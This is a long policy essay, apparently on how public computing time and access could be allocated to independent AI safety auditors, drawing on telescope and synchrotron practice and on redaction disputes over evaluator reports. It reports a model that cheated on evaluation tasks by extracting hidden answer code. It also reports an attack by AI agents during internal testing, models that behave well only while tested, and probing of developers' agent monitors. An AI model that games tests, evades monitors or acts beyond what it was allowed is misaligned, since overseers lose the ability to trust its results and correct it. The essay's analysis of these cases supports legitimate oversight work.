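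*NAIRR Program*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), describes a later call that opened in May 2024 and offered 12 months of access. Applicants had to work at US institutions, including universities, nonprofits, government bodies, and small companies with federal grants. A US nonprofit evaluator would therefore be eligible, but a foreign one would not. One of the call's focus areas was AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Neither call set a standard award size. Applicants estimated what they needed, and the organisers matched them to a machine.

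These calls made safety evaluation eligible for machine time, but that doesn't prove reviewers awarded it any. Their speed is more encouraging. The pilot decided by the end of each month on requests that arrived by the 15th, so even an applicant who just missed the deadline would wait only about six weeks.

**Canada.** The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs a yearly competition for the national research computing platform, which serves more than 20,000 researchers, including over 5,800 faculty at Canadian institutions. The competition received 702 applications for 2025. The Alliance counts GPU time in a standard unit that gives faster chips more weight. Applicants asked for 43,862 of these units for a year, more than twice the platform's capacity of 19,475, and received 13,673, or 31 percent of the request. Based on the Alliance's costs, the GPU awards were worth about 16 million Canadian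 dollars. The Alliance's report breaks down the awards by machine, not topic, so it doesn't show how much went to safety evaluation.

Applicants must ask for at least 25 units, worth about 29,000 Canadian dollars. Renting eight H100s for four weeks costs 13,440 US dollars, which is below that minimum. A smaller project at a Canadian institution can use idle capacity, but no amount is guaranteed.

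The Alliance also scales requests down, which Webb's reviewers may not do. The reduction depends on the application's score, the size of the research group, past GPU use and other factors. A smaller award means fewer simulations for many research projects, but it weakens what an audit can conclude. With 31 percent of the rollouts needed to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator could rule out only a rate of about one in 3,100. Evaluators who expected a cut would ask for three times what they needed, and the Alliance already finds that most applicants request more GPU time than they use. It would be better to approve fewer audits and grant their requests in full.

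### Panels favour new work

Auditors have to run the same test on each new version of a model, and a second team should sometimes repeat a surprising result. Peer reviewers tend to give such repeat work lower scores. INCITE ranks proposals mainly by impact, and the AIRR guidance rewards ambition and novelty, although it also allows for a "significant opportunity" that would not exist without the machine. Webb goes further and requires a special justification for observing the same target again with the same instrument and settings.

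That rule makes sense for observing most galaxies because they look the same a year later, but an AI model may change within a month and keep the same name.

One solution is a separate track in which replications compete only with one another. INCITE has similarly committed 10 percent of its computing time since 2022 to researchers within ten years of their doctorate. Their proposals go through the ordinary review, and the good ones are then considered separately. Fourteen early-career projects won awards for 2026. Inviting a kind of work without setting aside time for it may achieve less. The Webb telescope's new initiative for long-term monitoring drew 49 proposals in Cycle 5, of which five won time, about the same success rate as for other proposals.

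Reviewers on a replication track would instead ask whether the earlier result still matters, whether the model has changed since, and whether the new team can repeat the method. A full review may be unnecessary when the same team runs an approved test on a new version of the model. Canada's competition has a "fast track" that gives applications only a technical review.

### A proposal can give the test away

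Reviewers need to know something about a test to judge it, but the more they know, the more the developer could learn from them and use to prepare the model.

Existing schemes give limited protection to confidential proposals. The NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several participating sites would read their requests, and it published the title and abstract of every project it supported. A company that contributed machines and also developed the model under test could learn about the audit before it began. INCITE also bars proprietary information from proposals. Canada's reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements. The AIRR guidance forbids reviewers to paste applications into AI tools, which is sensible because the company being audited might own the tool.

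A proposal could instead have an open part and a sealed part. The open part would state the claim, the access needed, the number of rollouts and the reasoning behind that number. The sealed part would contain the tasks, the prompts and the scoring rules, and only two or three reviewers with no ties to the developer would read it. Proposals for the Webb telescope already have two versions, though for another purpose. Reviewers see one without the investigators' names, and STScI holds the full one.

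The evaluator could also show afterwards that the plan had not changed to suit the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and any change to the file produces a different string. The evaluator publishes the string before the audit and the file after it, and anyone can check that they match. Adding random text to the file stops the developer from discovering the plan early by testing guesses against the string.

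Sealing keeps the tasks secret only until the test runs. If the model is on the developer's servers, the developer receives the prompts and can save them and train on them. Repeating the audit would then require new tasks of the same difficulty.

### Too few independent reviewers

More than 500 reviewers assessed proposals for Cycle 5 of the James Webb Space Telescope. For the 2025 awards of INCITE, a supercomputing program, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility counted 108 reviewers. By contrast, few people have tested frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and many of them work or have worked for a developer, or depend on one for access.

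Distributed review makes this worse. In a round of 1,700 proposals, a reviewer who unfairly marks down five rivals barely improves their own chances. If ten evaluation groups compete for three awards, five unfair marks lower the scores of more than half of the reviewer's nine competitors. AIRR can reject the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores, but spite is hard to tell from an honest low opinion in such a small group. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, also works on detecting collusion rings, in which researchers arrange to review one another's work favourably.

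The most promising fix is to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. A statistician can judge whether a sample is big enough, a security researcher can judge an attack, and a virologist can judge whether a question about viruses is serious. STScI warns Webb applicants that few or none of their reviewers may know their exact subfield, and tells them to write accordingly. Evaluators could write their proposals the same way. Specialists with ties to a developer could answer the panel's factual questions without voting.

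Groups could also take turns, reviewing proposals in rounds where they are not competing. This removes the direct incentive to mark down a rival, but reviewers could still be tempted to return a favour.

### Chips without a model

An evaluator who wins time on a public supercomputer can run any open-weight model that fits on it. The evaluator can also use the time to read transcripts with another model, train probes or develop new methods. The award gives no right to use a closed-weight model, such as an unreleased version of GPT-6.

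Astronomers have a similar problem when a project needs two telescopes that belong to different institutions. If a team had to apply for each separately, it might win time on only one and get only part of the data it needs. Teams can therefore request time on both Webb and a partner observatory in a single joint proposal. Ten of the winning programmes in Cycle 5 combined Webb with Hubble, and one of those also used the European X-ray telescope XMM-Newton.

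A joint award for audits would combine computing with a stated level of access to a named model for a stated time. The NAIRR pilot provides some of what this requires, since it lets researchers request models as well as machines. But observatories that join such a scheme want their telescopes used for good astronomy, while a developer may not want a particular test to happen at all.

INCITE requires every institution on a winning team to sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in, and warns that a delay can put the award at risk. If an audit award depended on a developer's signature in the same way, the developer could stop an unwelcome audit by negotiating slowly. To prevent this, the public body could ask developers to sign standard terms before the call for proposals opens. A developer could still refuse, but it would have to do so before anyone had proposed a test, and could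 not give the choice of evaluator as its reason.

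## Time held back for urgent and repeated work

Standard terms signed in advance don't help an evaluator who gets computing time only after the model is on sale. At Webb and INCITE, about nine to 11 months pass between a call for proposals and first use, while evaluators usually have days or weeks. Observatories have a similar problem when a star explodes between two calls, so they hold back some time for events they can't schedule. They also commit time well ahead to work that must be repeated.

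### How long evaluators get

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a repost of METR's report. METR had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 through an interface (METR, 2026), and ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, according to its 2026 summary of that work. Charnock and colleagues report one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

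| Model | Evaluator | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |

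The European code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. In the table, only METR's four weeks with GPT-5 reached that figure. The table covers only published periods, which may not be typical.

Sometimes an evaluator gets no testing time. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models before release. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

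When an evaluator has little time, it relies more on what the developer tells it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It used its own tests only as a supplement. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. To do so, it would have had to build more hard tasks, which takes more than a few days.

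Some problems appear only once testing has begun. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person takes) at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Running the same tasks again would mostly have produced more cheating, so an evaluator would need time to repair the tasks more than it would need extra compute.

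Longer windows also have a drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators who start early may test a different version from the one the public gets. METR (2026) wrote its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, based on a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and published them on 9 November.

### The case for testing before the end

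Apollo Research argues, for three reasons, that even a long testing window comes too late if it covers only the final version of a model. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model could then start running copies of itself without permission or try to corrupt its successor's training. Second, many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

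The attack on Hugging Face supports the first reason. OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing, so an evaluator waiting for the final version would have started too late to prevent it.

Tests of a model's final version delay its release, which gives the developer a reason to keep them short. Apollo Research expects that checks on copies saved earlier in training would cause no delay, because they can run while training continues. It also suggests that evaluators could develop their methods on an old training run, whose secrets matter less to the developer. Evaluators can schedule this work months ahead.

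I find no conflict between early and late tests here, only different claims to check.

 

Testing the final version is still the only way to get direct evidence about the product customers will use. To check a claim about how the developer trained the model, auditors need access during training, probably several times.

### How facilities handle events

Most large facilities let the director award some time outside the yearly competition. The institute that runs the Webb telescope can set aside up to 10 percent of observing time for this, and the European Southern Observatory up to 5 percent. Oak Ridge reserves about a fifth of its supercomputer time for its director to award. At the ALMA observatory, applicants review most of one another's proposals, and requests for the director's time are one of the few exceptions, according to Physics Today.

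Discretionary time suits unexpected events. At the end of 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that for a few weeks seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. A team won discretionary time on Webb and measured the asteroid's size in March 2025, long before the next yearly round of proposals could have led to an observation.

Astronomers know that other events, such as bright supernovae, will happen, but not when or where. They can plan for them by submitting a target-of-opportunity proposal, which goes through the ordinary review before the event. The proposal describes the kind of event, the conditions that would justify interrupting the schedule, and the observations the team would make. If the panel approves it, the team can ask the observatory to activate the programme when a suitable event occurs. Staff then check only that the event meets the conditions and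 that the telescope can see it.

Responding quickly may force staff to rebuild a schedule that other teams are counting on. Webb's operators class a request as disruptive if the telescope must turn to the target within 14 days, and they accept a limited number of these. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope has a faster mode for gamma-ray bursts, flashes that can fade within minutes. An approved team's computer can automatically send the telescope a new target and interrupt the observation in progress. In 2006 the telescope began recording one burst's light less than eight minutes after a satellite detected it.

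X-ray sources can often fit in urgent work without cancelling anyone's booking, because a single protein crystal may take only minutes to measure. Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, for example, accepts rapid-access proposals throughout the year for some of its experimental stations.

### How facilities handle work that recurs

Applying separately for every observation is a lot of work. Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil, the astronomer who has won time on Hubble, told Physics Today that she writes proposals every other month. Facilities reduce this work for long projects by approving several years at once, as INCITE does.

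Many X-ray sources also grant blocks of time to groups. Several laboratories that study proteins can form a block allocation group and submit one proposal for many projects. The facility gives the group regular sessions, usually for a year or two, and the members decide whose crystals to measure in each. A laboratory with a crystal ready can use the group's next session instead of waiting for the next call for proposals. The facility gives up some control, since its reviewers never rank the individual crystals.

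Evaluators' work also recurs, but less regularly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on models from 2025, and the gaps between their dates range from 6 to 104 days. In September 2026 METR published its findings on two Anthropic models and finished its observations on a third. A block grant could have covered all of those dates, whereas a yearly call could not have matched computing to any of them.

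Some recurring work doesn't depend on a release, so a developer and an evaluator can agree on dates for it well in advance. METR staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

### A standing approval for auditors

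A public machine could combine these arrangements for audits:

1. An evaluator submits a proposal for a kind of test, such as whether a new model can carry out a long cyberattack, and states how much computing each test needs.
2. A panel reviews the method, the team's security and its financial ties once, and grants a number of GPU-hours for the next two years.
3. The proposal names the triggers that release part of the grant.
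4. When a trigger occurs, the evaluator sends a short notice, and the facility's staff confirm within a day that it meets the conditions.
5. Other users' jobs save their progress and stop, and the evaluator's job starts.
6. Time that the evaluator hasn't used by an agreed date returns to other users.

AISI has suggested three kinds of event that should prompt new tests. A model may overtake the previous best on general benchmarks, either in training or after release. The developer may change a released system, for instance by connecting it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it. Or outsiders may develop something, such as a better agent program, that gets more out of an unchanged model. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would be a fourth reason to test again.

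Outsiders can see a release or a new agent program, but they need the developer to tell them when a model in training overtakes the previous best, so that trigger would require a duty to notify. Investigating an incident also depends on information from the developer. The outside researchers and OpenAI agreed on the questions 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Reserved chips could have been ready sooner, but the researchers would have had no transcripts to analyse.

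A developer controls its own releases, whereas nobody controls when a star explodes, so the developer could exploit badly written triggers. It could call a large change an update if only "major" releases counted, or use up the evaluator's grant with a run of trivial updates if every update counted. Tying the trigger to a measured jump in ability, and also running a short test of every new version, would make both tactics harder.

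Block grants also favour groups that already have one. A new group can't show that its test works until it has run the test, and established groups may hold most of the reserve by then. The facility could leave part of the reserve unassigned, so that its director can award time to newcomers and for incidents that no approved plan covers.

An evaluator would also need some compute between triggers. METR's experience with Claude Mythos 5 shows how quickly a set of tasks becomes too easy. A group that only reruns its old test on each new model will eventually learn little from it, so the grant should cover building harder tasks and trying them out on models that are already available.

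### How far a reserve would go

A public machine with 1,024 GPUs would offer about 8.97 million GPU-hours a year. Reserving a fifth of them, roughly Oak Ridge's discretionary share, would provide 1.79 million for audits. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that time would be worth about $4.5 million.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on 16 H200 chips. Running one copy for a week takes 16 × 168 = 2,688 GPU-hours, so the reserve covers about 667 such runs a year. That looks like plenty, because if four developers each released six models a year and three evaluators tested each model once, the tests would take only 72 runs.

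But one copy may be far too slow. If each rollout lasts an hour, an evaluator with a week to complete the 30,000 rollouts needed to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 must run about 179 at once. If one copy of the model can handle eight at a time, the evaluator needs 23 copies, or 368 chips. The table compares this with other uses of the same reserve.

| Work on a trillion-parameter model | Chips | GPU-hours | Number the reserve covers in a year |
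|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for a week | 16 | 2,688 | 667 |
| Full fine-tuning for a week | 120 | 20,160 | 88 |
| 30,000 one-hour rollouts in a week | 368 | 61,824 | 29 |
| A week of fine-tuning, then 30,000 rollouts | 120, then 368 | 81,984 | 21 |

If the reserve were Webb's 10 percent instead of a fifth of the machine, it would cover 14 of the week-long sets of rollouts. At the European Southern Observatory's 5 percent, it would cover seven. These results depend heavily on the figure of eight rollouts per copy, which is a guess. If a copy could handle 32, six copies would be enough, and a fifth of the machine would cover 111 sets.

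The reserve also has to be available when an audit needs it. A fifth of the machine is about 205 chips, so a fixed partition of that size could not supply the 368 needed to finish the 30,000 rollouts in a week. It has room for 12 copies, which would take 13 days. That is too long for evaluators with a week or less, as was the case with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-6 Astra. To meet a one-week deadline, the facility would have to take chips from other users and make up their lost time later. Three such audits in the same week would need 1,104 chips, more than the whole machine has.

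Larger models make this worse. A model with five trillion parameters needs 72 chips per copy if the facility assigns whole eight-chip servers. Twenty-three copies would take 1,656 chips, so the evaluator would have to run fewer rollouts or a longer test.

Between releases, the facility could use the reserved chips for jobs that can stop at short notice, so most of the reserved time need not be wasted. Users who accept interruptions would probably want something in return, such as a larger allocation.

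### The release date

All these figures apply only if the evaluator has permission to run the model. The developer decides when that permission begins and when the model goes on sale, and reserving time on a public machine changes neither date. A standing approval lets an evaluator with three days of access use them for testing instead of paperwork, but it doesn't extend the access.

Extra chips also can't make up for a shortage of auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A small group that must test three models in a month may run out of staff before GPU-hours.

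Governments can sometimes change the timing of a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a preview limited to a small group of partners on 26 June at the US government's request, and planned general release in the following weeks. Evaluators could use such a preview to continue testing, although METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the day the preview began.

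A regulator could go further and bar a developer from releasing a model until 20 business days after evaluators get working access. A developer that delayed access would delay its own release, and a substantial change to the model would restart the 20 days. The developer could still use the model internally in the meantime.

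## Proprietary periods and the right to publish

An evaluator that gets 20 business days with a model may still be unable to publish what it finds. Under the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic now use, the developer sees the report first and can ask for parts of it to be removed. Scientific facilities also allow results to be withheld, under two different practices that are both called "proprietary". Astronomers get to use their own data for a period before others can see it, while companies using X-ray and neutron sources can pay to keep their results secret permanently.

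### A head start for astronomers

The Webb telescope's data go into a public archive, but at first only the team that proposed the observation can open them. Astronomers used to call this the proprietary period, and STScI now calls it the exclusive access period. For requests of up to 130 hours, it normally lasts 12 months from when the data enter the archive, though applicants can choose six months, three months or none. Larger programmes, and "Treasury" programmes that collect data for many teams to use, have no exclusive period unless the applicants request and justify one. The review panel can approve the observations but refuse the exclusive period.

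According to STScI, the Large and Treasury programmes in Cycle 5 gave everyone immediate access to data from more than 2,275 of the about 8,000 hours awarded. Hubble's normal proprietary period has been six months since 2017, when STScI cut it from 12.

Data in the archive become public automatically when the proprietary period ends. Outsiders know what the archive holds before then, because STScI publishes the investigators' names, the title, the abstract and every target and exposure of each approved programme.

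In 2022 NASA considered ending Webb's exclusive period as part of a push for open science. The public pays for the telescope, and a closed archive slows other teams. An observation from October 2026, for example, can stay closed until October 2027. If next year's proposal deadline again falls at the end of September, no other team can use the data to plan a proposal for that round.

Slashdot's *NASA's Plan To Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy* objects that an astronomer might spend years on an idea and months on a proposal, win scarce telescope time, and then lose the discovery to someone who downloaded the data. To avoid that, teams would have to rush, which a large group with software ready and several people free to work on the data could manage, but a lecturer with a full teaching load and one student probably could not. Hurried analysis also produces more mistakes.

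There is little evidence to settle the argument. *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space* cites an earlier analysis that linked larger awards of Webb time to larger teams and to data without an exclusive period. But STScI makes data from the largest programmes open by default, so the link partly reflects its rules. The analysis also doesn't show how a small team would do if its data were open from the first day.

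NASA also couldn't act alone, because its written agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specify one year, as *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* reported. EURECA (2025), an astronomy group, still described the change as "under discussion" in slides for applicants, and the Cycle 6 rules keep the 12-month period.

### Paying for secrecy at X-ray and neutron sources

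The US Department of Energy runs X-ray and neutron sources and charges nothing for time on them if the user intends to publish the results. A user who wants to keep the results secret has to pay the full cost. A drug company might pay to see how a candidate drug attaches to a protein before its competitors know it is working on that protein. The facility needs to know enough about the sample to handle it safely, but the company never has to release the measurements.

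A drug company can keep its research secret indefinitely, unlike an astronomer, whose proprietary period ends. But the public isn't paying for the company's research, and nobody else is relying on the results. If the company later wants to convince a regulator that the drug works, it has to produce evidence.

Both practices protect the people who do the research. Publication can't help or harm a galaxy, and the drug company is studying its own sample. In an AI audit, the restrictions mainly protect the company being audited, which may want outsiders to believe a claim without seeing all the evidence for it.

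### What evaluators may publish

Older contracts gave the developer more control. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. They also treated all output from an unreleased model, the evaluator's work on it, and the terms of the contract as confidential.

The agreements of late 2026 are more open. The evaluators write their own reports and can reveal that a company has restricted them, though the details vary.

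| Evaluator | What the company can seek to remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
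| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |

OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report before release and to request redactions. Transluce can appeal a redaction the same way it can appeal a refusal of access, so everyone who might settle the dispute works for OpenAI or sits on the board of the foundation that controls it.

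Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The ban is a useful protection but hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding about a training run will nearly always contain confidential information, and OpenAI could usually cite that as its reason for the redaction.

**Internal models.** Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This could distort its report. If Transluce found that an internal model often deceives its users and that the released models rarely do, its public report could contain only the reassuring results, plus a statement that a restriction had affected its conclusions. The ban covers the kind of model that outsiders have most reason to ask about, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in internal testing.

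Under the 2025 contract, a model counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed date of publication. An evaluator could therefore wait for the release and then ask for approval. Transluce has not announced whether its own ban lifts in the same way. Even if it does, the ban would never lift for some internal models, because they are never released.

Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

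Such a rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong or out of date, and outsiders can later hold the company to a formal statement. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning during training, and nobody wrote the warning down, Apollo has no independent way to establish that this happened.

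Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and OpenAI could often guess who had said it, because it approves in advance many of the people Apollo talks to. An employee who realises this may keep quiet. An evaluator could reduce the risk by speaking to many people about each subject and then submitting its requests together.

Evaluators have less control when their findings appear in the developer's documents. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording. METR disclosed this process on its website. Readers of such a summary can't tell which sentences the company changed.

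### METR's redacted evidence

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a company letting an evaluator publish an unwelcome conclusion but not the evidence for it. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

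Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore hinder readers more than the loss of a few clear measurements would. Another expert might estimate a speed-up of 1.5 or 3 from the same material, but nobody outside the two organisations can currently analyse it.

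METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

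The public sentence was more definite than the private one, though not false, on a question where a factor of two mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with the private version could have compared the two sentences.

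Evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The October assessment dealt with the pace of Anthropic's research, which is probably one of the things a competitor would most like to know. If evaluators keep getting deeper access, more of their best evidence may be information that competitors would want.

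On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and conceded about the redactions: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

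Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, this time asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne rightly pointed out that Anthropic had justified the redactions by saying publication would help competitors, but a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. A confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked.

Leaks are a real risk, since the committee has 11 members as well as staff. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few people read the report in a secure room, without phones or copies. The committee has little leverage if Anthropic refuses again. Its *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published two weeks before the exchange, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI policy.

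### Reasons to keep some things secret

An auditor who finds that a model can design a dangerous virus, or a working attack on software that people still use, should not publish the design. Readers need to know that the model succeeded, how often, and how much help it had, and an auditor can usually report this without including the design. Anthropic makes this argument for part of what it withholds, which it thinks could help malicious actors.

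If an auditor finds a way to switch off a developer's monitoring, publishing it before the developer has fixed the fault would put users at risk. Constantin reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 give developers time to fix problems that auditors find before the findings are published. Security researchers have long given software makers similar time, often 90 days. The deadline is important because a company that could delay publication until it had fixed the fault would have little reason to hurry.

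Tests also lose their value when developers can train on them. An auditor who wants to reuse 200 hacking tasks on next year's model has to withhold most of them from the report, and might publish ten as examples. Like an exclusive period, this secrecy protects the auditor's work, and the auditor can end it by retiring the test and publishing it in full.

Anthropic's argument about accelerating other developers is harder to judge. If faster AI research is itself dangerous, publishing a method for speeding it up could make the danger worse. The same redaction protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Byrne saw the redaction as more evidence that frontier companies put competition before public safety. An outsider can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more, because both would lead the company to remove the same paragraphs.

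### Limiting the secrecy

The most useful rule auditors can take from astronomy is that secrecy ends unless someone justifies extending it. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for something close to this in its open letter, which would allow redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

OpenAI has already signed contracts that limit how long confidentiality lasts. One excerpt it published in 2025 ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. That exception could cover nearly everything an auditor would want to publish about how a company trains its models.

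Two years is also a long time in AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Apollo Research was testing GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. If evidence about GPT-5 had stayed secret for two years after the model's release, readers would get it in August 2027, when few people would still need to decide whether to trust the model. Twelve months, as at Webb, would be better for most commercial information. The period should start when the auditor delivers its report to the developer. If it started when the model went on sale, it would never start for a model used only internally.

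At the end of the period, the developer could apply to keep a particular passage secret for longer, and somebody outside the company would decide. Webb's panels already make that kind of decision when they approve a large programme but refuse it exclusive access. Instructions for a weapon and customers' private conversations would have to remain unpublished permanently.

An expiry date helps outsiders check an old audit, and evaluators may be more careful if they know that others will eventually see the evidence. But an expiry date doesn't help a government that has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

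**A full copy for an oversight body.** A government in that position needs the unredacted report at once. Transluce will give its complete findings, including whatever it learns about internal models, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on the findings, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing. If it decides that a problem is tolerable, the public may never learn of it.

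A public body would be more independent, but it would also need people who can interpret the material. METR's specialists found the Anthropic evidence ambiguous, and the committee's 11 members of Parliament would probably find it harder to interpret. The committee could ask AISI to read the full report and answer a narrow question, such as whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. AISI already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, but it depends on the company's cooperation for that work, so a legal right to the report would make its answer easier to trust.

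**A public account of what is missing** is the easiest of the changes, and evaluators have already secured most of it. METR's table shows which of its conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

An account of this kind could also indicate whether the withheld evidence pointed towards greater or lesser risk. Suppose an auditor relied on ten findings, six of them alarming, and the developer redacted five of those six. A reader would see four reassuring findings, one alarming one and a worried conclusion, and might decide that the auditor had overreacted. A sentence stating that the withheld findings pointed towards greater risk would correct that impression without revealing any of them. If even that would reveal too much, the auditor could tell the oversight body instead.

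**Secrecy at full cost.** The Department of Energy's rule would be a weak penalty for AI developers because computing is too cheap. The auditor in the earlier example used 61,824 GPU-hours to complete 30,000 rollouts in a week, which would cost about $155,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, or about $155,000 every seven hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also already pay for much of the computing in their embedded assessments, so charging them for it would change little.

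The rule is more useful for separating private advice from tests that a developer uses in public. A developer that wants private advice, as OpenAI mainly does from Goodfire, could pay the full cost and keep the results private, but it could not then mention the test in a system card or safety case as outside confirmation of its claims. To use the test in public, it would have to accept an expiry date on the confidentiality, an unredacted copy for an oversight body and an account of what it had removed.

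## Facility staff and who runs the tests

A right to publish helps evaluators only if they can get the test to work. At X-ray sources and supercomputing centres, staff scientists help visiting teams get their experiments working. Evaluators of closed-weight models mostly do the engineering themselves or rely on the developer's engineers.

### At an X-ray source

The European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble, France, has 46 beamlines, the stations where X-rays from its accelerator reach an experiment. Around 10,000 scientists use them each year, according to *ESRF celebrates five years of the Extremely Brilliant Source*. ESRF's job notice *Beamline scientist in the Structural Biology group F/M* lists a staff of 700. That is about 15 people per beamline, though many of them presumably run the accelerator or work in the offices and don't deal with users.

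Staff check whether proposals are feasible, as Physics Today reports, and then help the teams that are awarded time. When ESRF schedules a project, it assigns one of its scientists as the team's local contact. According to ESRF's *Local Contact*, this person prepares the beamline, shows the visitors how to operate it and helps them set up the equipment around their samples. The local contact is on call from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, including weekends. But the visitors run the experiment themselves, and they must bring enough people to keep it running 24 hours a day.

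Some staff scientists do more than this. The Australian Synchrotron job description, ANSTO's *Beamline Scientist / Senior Beamline Scientist*, includes making scientific and technical decisions, correcting users' data and advising on its interpretation. ESRF also sells companies a confidential service in which they mail in samples and ESRF's staff measure them for a fixed price per sample.

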